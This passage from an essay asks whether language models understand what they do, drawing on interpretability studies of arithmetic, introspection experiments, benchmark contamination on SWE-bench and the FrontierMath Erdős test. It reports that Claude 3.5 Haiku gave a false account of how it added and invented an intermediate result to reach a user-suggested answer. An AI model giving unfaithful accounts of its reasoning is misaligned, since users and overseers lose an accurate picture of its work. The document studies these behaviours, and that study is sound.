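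For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main paths. In the first, which uses approximate sizes, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for results near 92. In the second, which uses only last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for results ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95.

Neither path could give the answer alone, but together they can give it exactly. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the rough estimate misses the true sum by less than 5, the true sum is the nearest number with the right last digit. For 36 + 59, any estimate between 90 and 100 works, so 92 is close enough. The method needs no carrying because the rough estimate already accounts for the tens.

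Unlike the school method, this method would break down on long numbers. To come within 5 of the sum of two ten-digit numbers, an estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in two billion, which would make calculating the last digit separately almost unnecessary.

The path for last digits depends on what the researchers call lookup-table features. The feature for 6 and 9 is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which covers 200 of the 10,000 sums. Fifty-five such features, one for each pair of digits regardless of order, would be enough to find the last digit of every sum.

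Interventions supported the division into two paths. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the rough path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size instead weakened the rough path but not the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, they might have expected 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The interventions are good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately, but weaker evidence for any exact account of how it combines them.

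The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model predicted the year 1995. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

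Although the model retrieves the answer to 6 + 9 from memory, it uses that small fact to work out minutes and publication years as well as sums, which counts against the memorisation objection.

### Arithmetic by many shortcuts

Researchers at the Technion in Israel had already found something similar in other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, solved short problems such as 226 − 68. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced each part's activity in turn with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer shifted. The parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, and in the later layers about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough.

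Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

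A made-up example shows how such rules can together pick out the answer to 226 − 68. A rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. Adding a rule for results ending in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for results between 140 and 165 leaves only 158. In the real models, each rule adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit it rather than eliminating the others, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

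Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching off all the neurons for one rule. On problems to which that rule applied, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, because several other rules still favoured the right answer. The model usually got a problem wrong when they switched off the neurons for all the rules that applied to it, but switching off the same number of neurons for other rules reduced accuracy much less.

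The rules are not perfectly reliable. Llama 3 made mistakes even on problems with numbers below 1,000, where the school method, applied correctly, always gives the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more neurons were associated with the problems the model got wrong, though they had expected that too few rules might apply to those problems. Together, however, these neurons contributed less to the right answer. A rule for even numbers, for instance, might fail to respond to 226.

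They also tracked how the rules developed in Pythia, an open model with published checkpoints from its training. The rules built up gradually from early in training, with no sign that they replaced an older method. The small network for modular addition, by contrast, first memorised its sums and then switched to a general procedure.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorisation. They acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the categories reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also acknowledge that the models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a method closer to the one taught at school.

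### Understanding spread over many mechanisms

A teacher has good reason to doubt that a pupil understands word problems if the pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, warn against drawing the same conclusion about a language model that relies on rules of thumb. A rule that would be unreliable alone may be part of a reliable combination, as the rough estimate is in 36 + 59.

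They call language models polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer and may support, duplicate or outweigh one another. They compare a model to a jury that deliberates for several days with new jurors every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes from earlier days and add their own. Some are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury delivers one verdict even though no juror understands the whole case.

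Queloz and Beckmann think people still need to ask what such a system understands, because the answer affects how far they should trust it. A doctor who consults a model about an unusual patient wants to know whether its diagnosis depends on how the disease's causes and symptoms are connected or only on how medical texts are worded. A mathematical description of the network would be equally correct in both cases, so it cannot help her find out which is true. If she judges the model's pattern-matching by whether it follows the structure of the disease, she is still relying on the idea of understanding, even if she calls it something else.

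Their definition depends on what they call sound circuitry. This is any arrangement of features, connections and circuits that mirrors the structure of a subject closely enough for the task and makes use of that structure. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if four conditions hold:

- It contains sound circuitry for the task.
- The case activates that circuitry.
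- The model applies the circuitry correctly to the case.
- The circuitry controls the answer, without less reliable mechanisms outweighing it.

Several mechanisms may meet these conditions together when none could alone, and different mechanisms may meet them in different cases. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish how deeply a model understands, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from how strongly that circuitry controls its behaviour. A model with shallow understanding will make many mistakes, as will one with deep understanding that only weakly controls its behaviour, so test scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

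Some findings fit this definition. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study in which Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, a close relative of one of Nikankin's models, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The neurons represent numbers on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like an isolated rule of thumb, but it could be part of a representation with a period of 2. Two teams may therefore describe the same mechanism differently, one as a bag of shortcuts and the other as a single method with many parts.

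However, a pocket calculator meets all four conditions for addition. Its circuits mirror the structure of addition exactly, every sum activates them, and nothing else controls the display. Few people would say that it understands what it is doing, which is a good reason to resist the definition. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that they designed the definition for deciding when to trust AI models, and that a calculator deserves complete trust within its narrow scope. But this supports the critic's point that a system can deserve trust without understanding anything.

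Unlike a calculator, Haiku can recognise when to add without a person deciding first. It started adding, for example, when it processed a journal's volume number. That comes closer to grasping how addition is connected with other things. But Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model recognises that addition is appropriate in such a variety of texts, which is the step a critic would most want to examine.

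Another reason for doubt is that someone who understands a rule can usually follow it, explain it and notice when others break it. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the ABAB rhyme scheme. The model correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme. But when they asked it to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". It then correctly said that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme.

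Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the model could explain the rule and detect the error, so the appearance of understanding had some basis, even if that basis had too little control over the writing of the poem. If understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect, this is a real failure, because the link between knowing the rule and following it was missing. But it shows a gap in the model's understanding of rhyme schemes, not a complete lack of it. Spreading an ability over many mechanisms is compatible with understanding as long as the mechanisms work together, as they do for 36 + 59.

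### What the model said about its method

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced the answer in this version of the conversation, and found the same features for rough size and last digits. The trace covers only part of the model, so there could be a carry somewhere else, but the two paths that the interventions confirmed do not need one.

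The mismatch is less surprising given how the model learned. Its training text contains many explanations of addition, nearly all of which describe carrying, and predicting that text taught it to explain sums the same way. It learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters made its answers more accurate, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its calculation.

When asked why it had given its answer, Haiku described its process falsely but justified the answer well. Every step in its reply is correct, and anyone who follows the steps will see that 36 + 59 must be 95. Justifying an answer is different from reporting the process that produced it, as in Turing's example of the sonnet, so the reply is weaker evidence for the own-reasons objection than it first seems.

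The own-reasons objection is therefore mistaken about this case if the requirement is a justification. If the requirement is an accurate report of the process, there is evidence that people often cannot give one either.

### Stockings and detergent

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who reviewed many experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

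In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, some containing "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs made them about twice as likely to name Tide. When asked why they had thought of it, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, as an outside observer would, rather than by observing the process directly. Haiku seems to have done the same. Its explanation described carrying, which is the most plausible account of how anyone would add 36 and 59. Nobody concludes that the shoppers understood nothing about stockings because they wrongly explained their choices, so a false report about a process is not enough to show that the speaker lacks understanding.

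A critic can answer that people explain how they did a sum much more accurately than why they chose a pair of stockings. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980, partly in reply to Nisbett and Wilson, that people can report accurately on information they are attending to while they work on a task. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying can say that they got 15 and then carried the 1, because they were attending to those steps.

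This is a real difference between Haiku and a person who works through the sum in steps, but most people can't explain how they do each step either. Most adults asked how they know that 6 + 9 is 15 can only say that they remember it, not how their brain found the memory. Haiku produced 95 at once, without writing any intermediate results, so its answer is more like an adult's recall of 6 + 9 than a sum worked out on paper. But an adult can at least say "I just know it", whereas Haiku described steps it had not taken.

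Making the model write out its steps before it answers does not solve the problem, because written reasoning is not a reliable record of how the model reaches its answer. When a user suggested an answer to a hard problem, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku worked backwards from that answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. People who can explain a method can usually use it too, so a good explanation is evidence of how they will handle the next problem. Haiku can explain carrying and can add, but its explanation doesn't show how it adds. A user can check whether the steps in such an explanation are correct, but the explanation isn't a reliable guide to where the model is likely to go wrong.

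### Planting a concept and asking about it

One false report does not show that language models can never report accurately on their internal states. Talking to them is unlikely to settle the question, because they have learned from a lot of text in which people describe their own thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a way to check a model's reports by planting a fact in the model's activity and comparing the reports with that fact.

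To plant the concept of text in capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activity on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activity on an ordinary prompt. The difference is a direction **v**, which he added to the model's activity **x** at one layer during a new conversation:

**x** → **x** + α**v**,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might have planted a thought, and asked whether the model noticed one and what it was about.

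Lindsey set four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That dependence has to be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written. Finally, the model has to register the state before reporting it. A model could fail this last condition and still give an accurate report. If someone stimulated the neurons that make it write "love" and asked what it was thinking about, it might write "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" had become the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed anything, because the planted concept makes its own name more likely but has no obvious connection with the word "yes".

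The two best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey planted it at the most suitable layer and strength. When the concept was capital letters, Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the planted thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one.

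Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of whether a model can give its own reasons. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in its internal activity earlier in the conversation, the model said the word was intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its internal activity before the word appeared.

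Lindsey is cautious about these results. The models failed much more often than they succeeded. They also added details that nobody could verify and that they may have invented, such as calling the planted thought overly intense. Planting a concept creates a situation that never arises in ordinary use. He also had only indirect evidence for his fourth condition, that the model registers its state before reporting it.

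### False alarms and a possible mechanism

A success rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that always claimed to notice a planted concept would never miss one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures both rates in open models. Some of its authors work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, so the study is not an independent check, but anyone can repeat it because the models' parameters are public. The paper also cites other groups that have observed the effect in open models.

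The main subject was Gemma 3, a model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and the researchers used 500 concepts. They compared three versions of it:

| Version of Gemma 3 | Said yes when there was a planted concept | Said yes when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After further training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

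The version trained only on text said yes just as often when no concept had been planted, so its answers didn't show whether one had been. The assistant seldom noticed a planted concept, but it never raised a false alarm. For the last version, the researchers removed a direction in the model's activity that makes it refuse requests, because they suspected that training assistants to deny having thoughts also stops them from reporting what they could detect. This version noticed 63.8 per cent of planted concepts and raised a false alarm in 7.3 per cent of trials without one. If half the trials contain a planted concept, its yes is right about 90 per cent of the time.

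The low rate of false alarms depended on how the researchers asked. There were still none when they told the model to be sceptical, or when they offered to let it talk about any concept it liked, which removed one motive for pretending to have noticed something. But when they asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning planted thoughts, it detected fewer concepts and raised more false alarms. The model also made things up when they asked it to write a story about an AI that reports its internal state.

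Some of the planted directions may simply push the model towards the word "yes", but this cannot explain all of the detections. If a direction only pushed the model towards "yes", the opposite direction should push it towards "no". The researchers tested this with 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting. For each pair, they planted the difference between the two concepts, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model reported a planted thought both times.

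The researchers traced the detections to two groups of features. One group, late in the model, favours the answer "no" by default. The other, in earlier layers, responds to many kinds of unusual activity and, when active enough, suppresses the features for "no". The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in still later layers. Detection of this kind gives the model some access to its own activity and satisfies Lindsey's requirement that the report depend on the internal state. But the features that add 36 and 59 are part of the model's normal activity, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would not help Haiku report that it had used a rough estimate and a last digit.

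## Coding tests, unsolved problems and answers already seen

Language models are unreliable at describing their own methods, so people judge them mostly by their test results. A test is evidence of understanding only if its questions are new to the model, and the scale of the training data makes this hard to guarantee. Researchers usually publish their tests, other people post and discuss the answers, and companies then train models on much of the public internet. According to the contaminated-test objection, a score proves nothing about understanding if the questions or answers were in the training data.

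Turing's interrogator makes up questions during the conversation and can follow up any answer, as an examiner does in an oral examination, so Turing did not face the problem in this form. A benchmark has neither advantage, because it compares models on a fixed set of questions so that every model faces the same task.

Suppose a model has seen half the problems in a benchmark and solves 90 per cent of those, but only 60 per cent of the others. Its score is

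0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 per cent.

Someone who knows only the total can't distinguish this model from one that would solve 75 per cent of new problems.

### A test made from real software bugs

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass all the hidden checks. Some of these fail on the old code, and the others make sure that nothing else has broken.

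Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI then asked software engineers to review 1,699 of its problems, with three reviewing each one, and in August 2024 published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 33 per cent of them at the time. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier.

That month OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many problems had faulty checks and that models had seen some of the problems in training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a critique of machine intelligence, cites the audit as a reason to doubt that high scores show general abilities. But only the evidence that models had seen problems in training supports the objection that the test was contaminated.

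To find faulty checks, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Often the checks required details missing from the description. One required a function called "get_annotation", the name in the developers' own fix, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other checks covered more than the description did. In one case they covered three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description given to the model included only one.

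Checks that reject correct solutions make scores too low. If nobody could honestly solve those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The faulty checks are a good reason not to use the test to rank the best models, but they aren't evidence that those models remembered the solutions that passed.

Other faults raise scores even when the model hasn't seen the answers in training. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 solutions that had passed the original test. For about a third of them, the bug report or the comments below it contained the solution, so the model could have copied it from the question. Some of the checks were also too weak to catch wrong solutions.

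### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. A model that supplies an unmentioned name has probably seen it before, so the faulty checks had become a crude way to detect recall. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

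OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies on every problem, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the official solution and wrote prompts to draw out any details the other model had seen in training. Another model checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of a task and the exact code change from a prompt containing little more than the problem's ID number.

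Independent researchers got a similar result. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each problem's description to a model piece by piece, without the code, and look for details that the model could not have got from the text. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65 per cent of the problems, and could recall part of the fix or of the hidden checks for more than 18 per cent.

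OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, after finding fewer and milder cases of recall in its questioning on that test. The best score on the new test's public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The company has since audited that test too.

### Disguising the old problems

A model that can recite a fix from memory may also be able to work it out. Researchers measure how much of a score depends on recall by comparing scores on old and new questions of the same kind, or by altering the old questions so that a remembered answer is less useful.

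Both methods became well known in 2024 through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems to match the old ones in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, but the best models of the time scored about the same on both. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple kept the old problems and varied the names and numbers. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. They fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem, but that is evidence that models are easily distracted, not that they rely on memory.

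Matched questions also help to measure recall on SWE-bench. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested how well models could name the files involved in a problem. The models named the right files up to 76 per cent of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53 per cent for files outside the benchmark. Models can evidently guess many files without being familiar with them, so the 76 per cent figure alone would have exaggerated the role of recall.

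Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to identify the contaminated problems and remove them. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so the researchers had to infer what it contained. They first asked a model to complete distinctive snippets of a project's code. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would get 10 per cent of the snippets right. The probability that it would get at least 8 out of 20 is

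Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(20−*i*), summed from *i* = 8 to 20, ≈ 0.0004,

so a model that does this well has very probably trained on the project. They then checked whether the fix was still part of the project's code when the model's training data ended. On three open models with known training data, the method worked well, with false alarms for fewer than one clean problem in ten.

Without the contaminated problems, the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified solved over 20 per cent fewer of the problems that take a programmer one to four hours. The effect of contamination shrank from 40 per cent for entries from 2023 to 5 per cent for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues think newer models are better at solving problems they haven't seen. This fits OpenAI's findings, because a model may have memorised the answer to a problem it can now solve without it. However, developers had later removed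 or replaced the fixes for many of the remaining problems, and these problems may have been harder for reasons other than the lack of contamination.

Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by disguising the same problems. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the parts near the bug so that they did the same thing in a different way. The name "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite". Four models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised problems. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change.

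The disguise might have made the problems harder, so the researchers also applied it to problems from after the models' release. The models took more steps on these, but their success rate did not fall. Familiarity is therefore the best explanation for the loss on the old problems, though a model can be familiar with a project without having stored the answer. Over 80 per cent of the models' extra steps went on finding their way around the code, and an experienced developer would also need longer if someone renamed everything in a familiar project. The models also kept the rest of their scores, which they could not have earned by recognising names. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, which may depend less on such cues.

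Outside programming, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classed 13.8 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics, as contaminated. Rewording the questions lowered six models' scores by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Rewording can easily make a legal question harder or less clear, so without a test of the same changes on new questions, the drop is only an upper estimate of how much recall contributes to the scores.

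Some researchers check models' answers for signs of recall. *DDBench* (2026) compared 204 successful fixes with the developers' originals. Forty-four shared no lines with the originals, and most of the close matches came from bugs that can be fixed in only a few ways. Word-for-word copying is therefore unlikely as a general explanation, but a model could remember the idea of a fix and write new code for it.

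### Tracing an answer to its sources

A more direct method is to find out which training documents an answer came from. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using an estimate called an influence function. It approximates how much more probable an answer would become if one document had counted slightly more in training:

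influence ≈ ∇ln *p*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ln *p*(document).

Each ∇ shows how to change the parameters to make a text more probable. If the changes for the document and the answer point the same way, learning the document helped produce the answer. The matrix *H* corrects for large differences in how much each parameter affects the model's predictions.

Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models, the larger with 35 billion parameters, and to five million documents from their training data. They asked factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. For the larger model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 37 per cent of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others too, and they often explained the method or contained code for it. The models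 seem to have learned a procedure from many examples of it, much as pupils do, instead of retrieving individual answers. The study covered only easy mathematics, and it searched a small sample of the training data, so it could have missed influential documents.

Interpretability researchers have also tried to separate recall from reasoning inside a model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire reasoned that the generally useful parts of a network affect its predictions on many texts, whereas parts that store one passage affect hardly any. They removed combinations of parameters that made little difference on average. One open model lost about 97 per cent of its ability to recite memorised passages but kept nearly all of its ability to solve logic problems. It also became clearly worse at arithmetic,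 which is less surprising given that Claude 3.5 Haiku retrieves the last digit of 6 + 9 from memory as one step in addition. A model can use both recall and reasoning to reach an answer.

Haiku also combined recall with inference when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. However, a circuit trace covers the choice of a single token, and a solution to a SWE-bench problem runs to thousands. Sparse autoencoders can help in a more limited way. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses their features to calculate a separate score for each concept in a test, which can reveal weak subjects even when the total score is good. But a feature for contract law is active whether the model remembers or works out the answer to a question about contracts.

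Developers could search their own training data, which would settle in many cases whether a model had already seen the answer. *SWE Atlas* (2026) mentions that Anthropic screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excludes the suspicious ones from its main results. Outsiders cannot search the data, so they have to trust that the screening works.

### Sixty-eight problems without known answers

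Using unsolved problems is one way around this difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such a test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The research organisation Epoch AI published it in September 2026, basing it on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

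Every model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Models could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, none later than 2022, but not the internet. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which did not count towards its score. Across all of the attempts it solved five problems:

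| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean.

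Problem 1, which Erdős first considered in 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about 0.22 × 2*ⁿ*. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for large enough *n*, the largest number can be below any given fraction of 2*ⁿ*.

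Astra could not have retrieved a stored solution if nobody had written one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published end date for the training data of any model it has tested is June 2026, before the first known solution to any of the problems. This argument assumes that the companies' dates are right and that nobody has overlooked an old proof. Mathematicians have found forgotten solutions to lesser Erdős problems, but most of these 68 had attracted much attention. The repeated successes are further evidence against retrieval, because a model reciting one stored proof would be unlikely to vary its argument. A first look suggested that there were three different arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

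The contaminated-test objection therefore fails for these five results. A critic can still claim that Astra only recombined known methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that it may have. They say that solutions to open problems often bring together existing ideas, that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. But this is also true of solutions by people. If a mathematician can combine known methods in a way nobody had thought of and still be said to understand, the critic needs some other reason to deny that the machine understands.

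The test does not address one such reason. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems. If choosing questions is part of understanding mathematics, the test gives no evidence of that part, because Bloom chose the questions.

By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68. Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Anyone can check the proofs written in Lean, and their validity doesn't depend on who found them. But Terence Tao complained in a lecture that year that companies announce successes without disclosing failures, costs or how much mathematicians helped. Until someone repeats the work under known conditions, the only evidence that a model did it alone is the company's word. The solved problems are also now public, so Epoch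 AI plans to exclude any that became available before a future model's training data ended.

### Tests made for people

Even a test made up of new questions may not measure a machine's understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and also write bad haiku. Anyone who defines it correctly can probably recognise one.

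They express this mathematically. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every correct use or definition and 0 to every incorrect one. The right interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

if *f* belongs to *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

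Any person who gets the keystone questions right has therefore understood the concept. A language model may have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but is wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. *Position* (2025) defends a similar view with the example that a heart monitor strapped to a robot's arm may display a number although the robot has no pulse.

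The conclusion is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports. A keystone works for models if they can have only the interpretations people have, but it would also work if their misunderstandings were entirely unlike people's, as long as each one caused at least one mistake on the keystone. So the question is whether models pass such tests while misunderstanding the concepts.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example, 40 per cent of those that involved editing one, and about 28 per cent of those that involved recognising one. The paper gives the last figure as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is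 the failure rate from guessing between two answers.

The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, less than 2 per cent. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, despite being more consistent on the first.

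A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and failing to apply one is not an especially inhuman mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not set people the same tasks. The post's author wishes they had, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also halves all the published failure rates to undo the scaling. This is right for recognising examples, but it makes the other two rates look half as large as they were.

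Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They made the keystone harder by requiring correct answers about several examples as well as a definition, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. So these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were better at defining concepts than at applying them, though the size of this gap in people is unknown.

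Keller and Eisenmann point out that a gap between human and machine performance proves that the machine lacks an ability only if the ability is all or nothing. A model that recognises 72 per cent of examples, where guessing would get 50, has grasped something about the concept. But a teacher who saw that result would not pass a student on the definition alone, and would have no reason to pass the model either. A score on one kind of question still predicts the score on further questions of the same kind, so a tester can check whether a model can apply a concept by asking it to judge, produce and correct new examples.

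## A child's words and a language model's

Two learners can need very different amounts of teaching to reach the same test score. A language model learns from vastly more words than a child does, and the data-quantity objection treats this difference as a sign that the model does not learn by understanding.

Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, the announcement of a competition in training models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year. That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but Alibaba has published a figure for Qwen3, a family of open models from April 2025. It trained them on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so for a child at the top of the range

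36 × 10¹² × 0.75 = 2.7 × 10¹³ words, and 2.7 × 10¹³ ÷ (8.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 320,000.

For a child at the bottom of the range, the ratio is about 1.1 million. Even at 7 million words a year, a person would need almost four million years to hear as many words as Qwen3 was trained on. Turing did not expect a gap this large, since he assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

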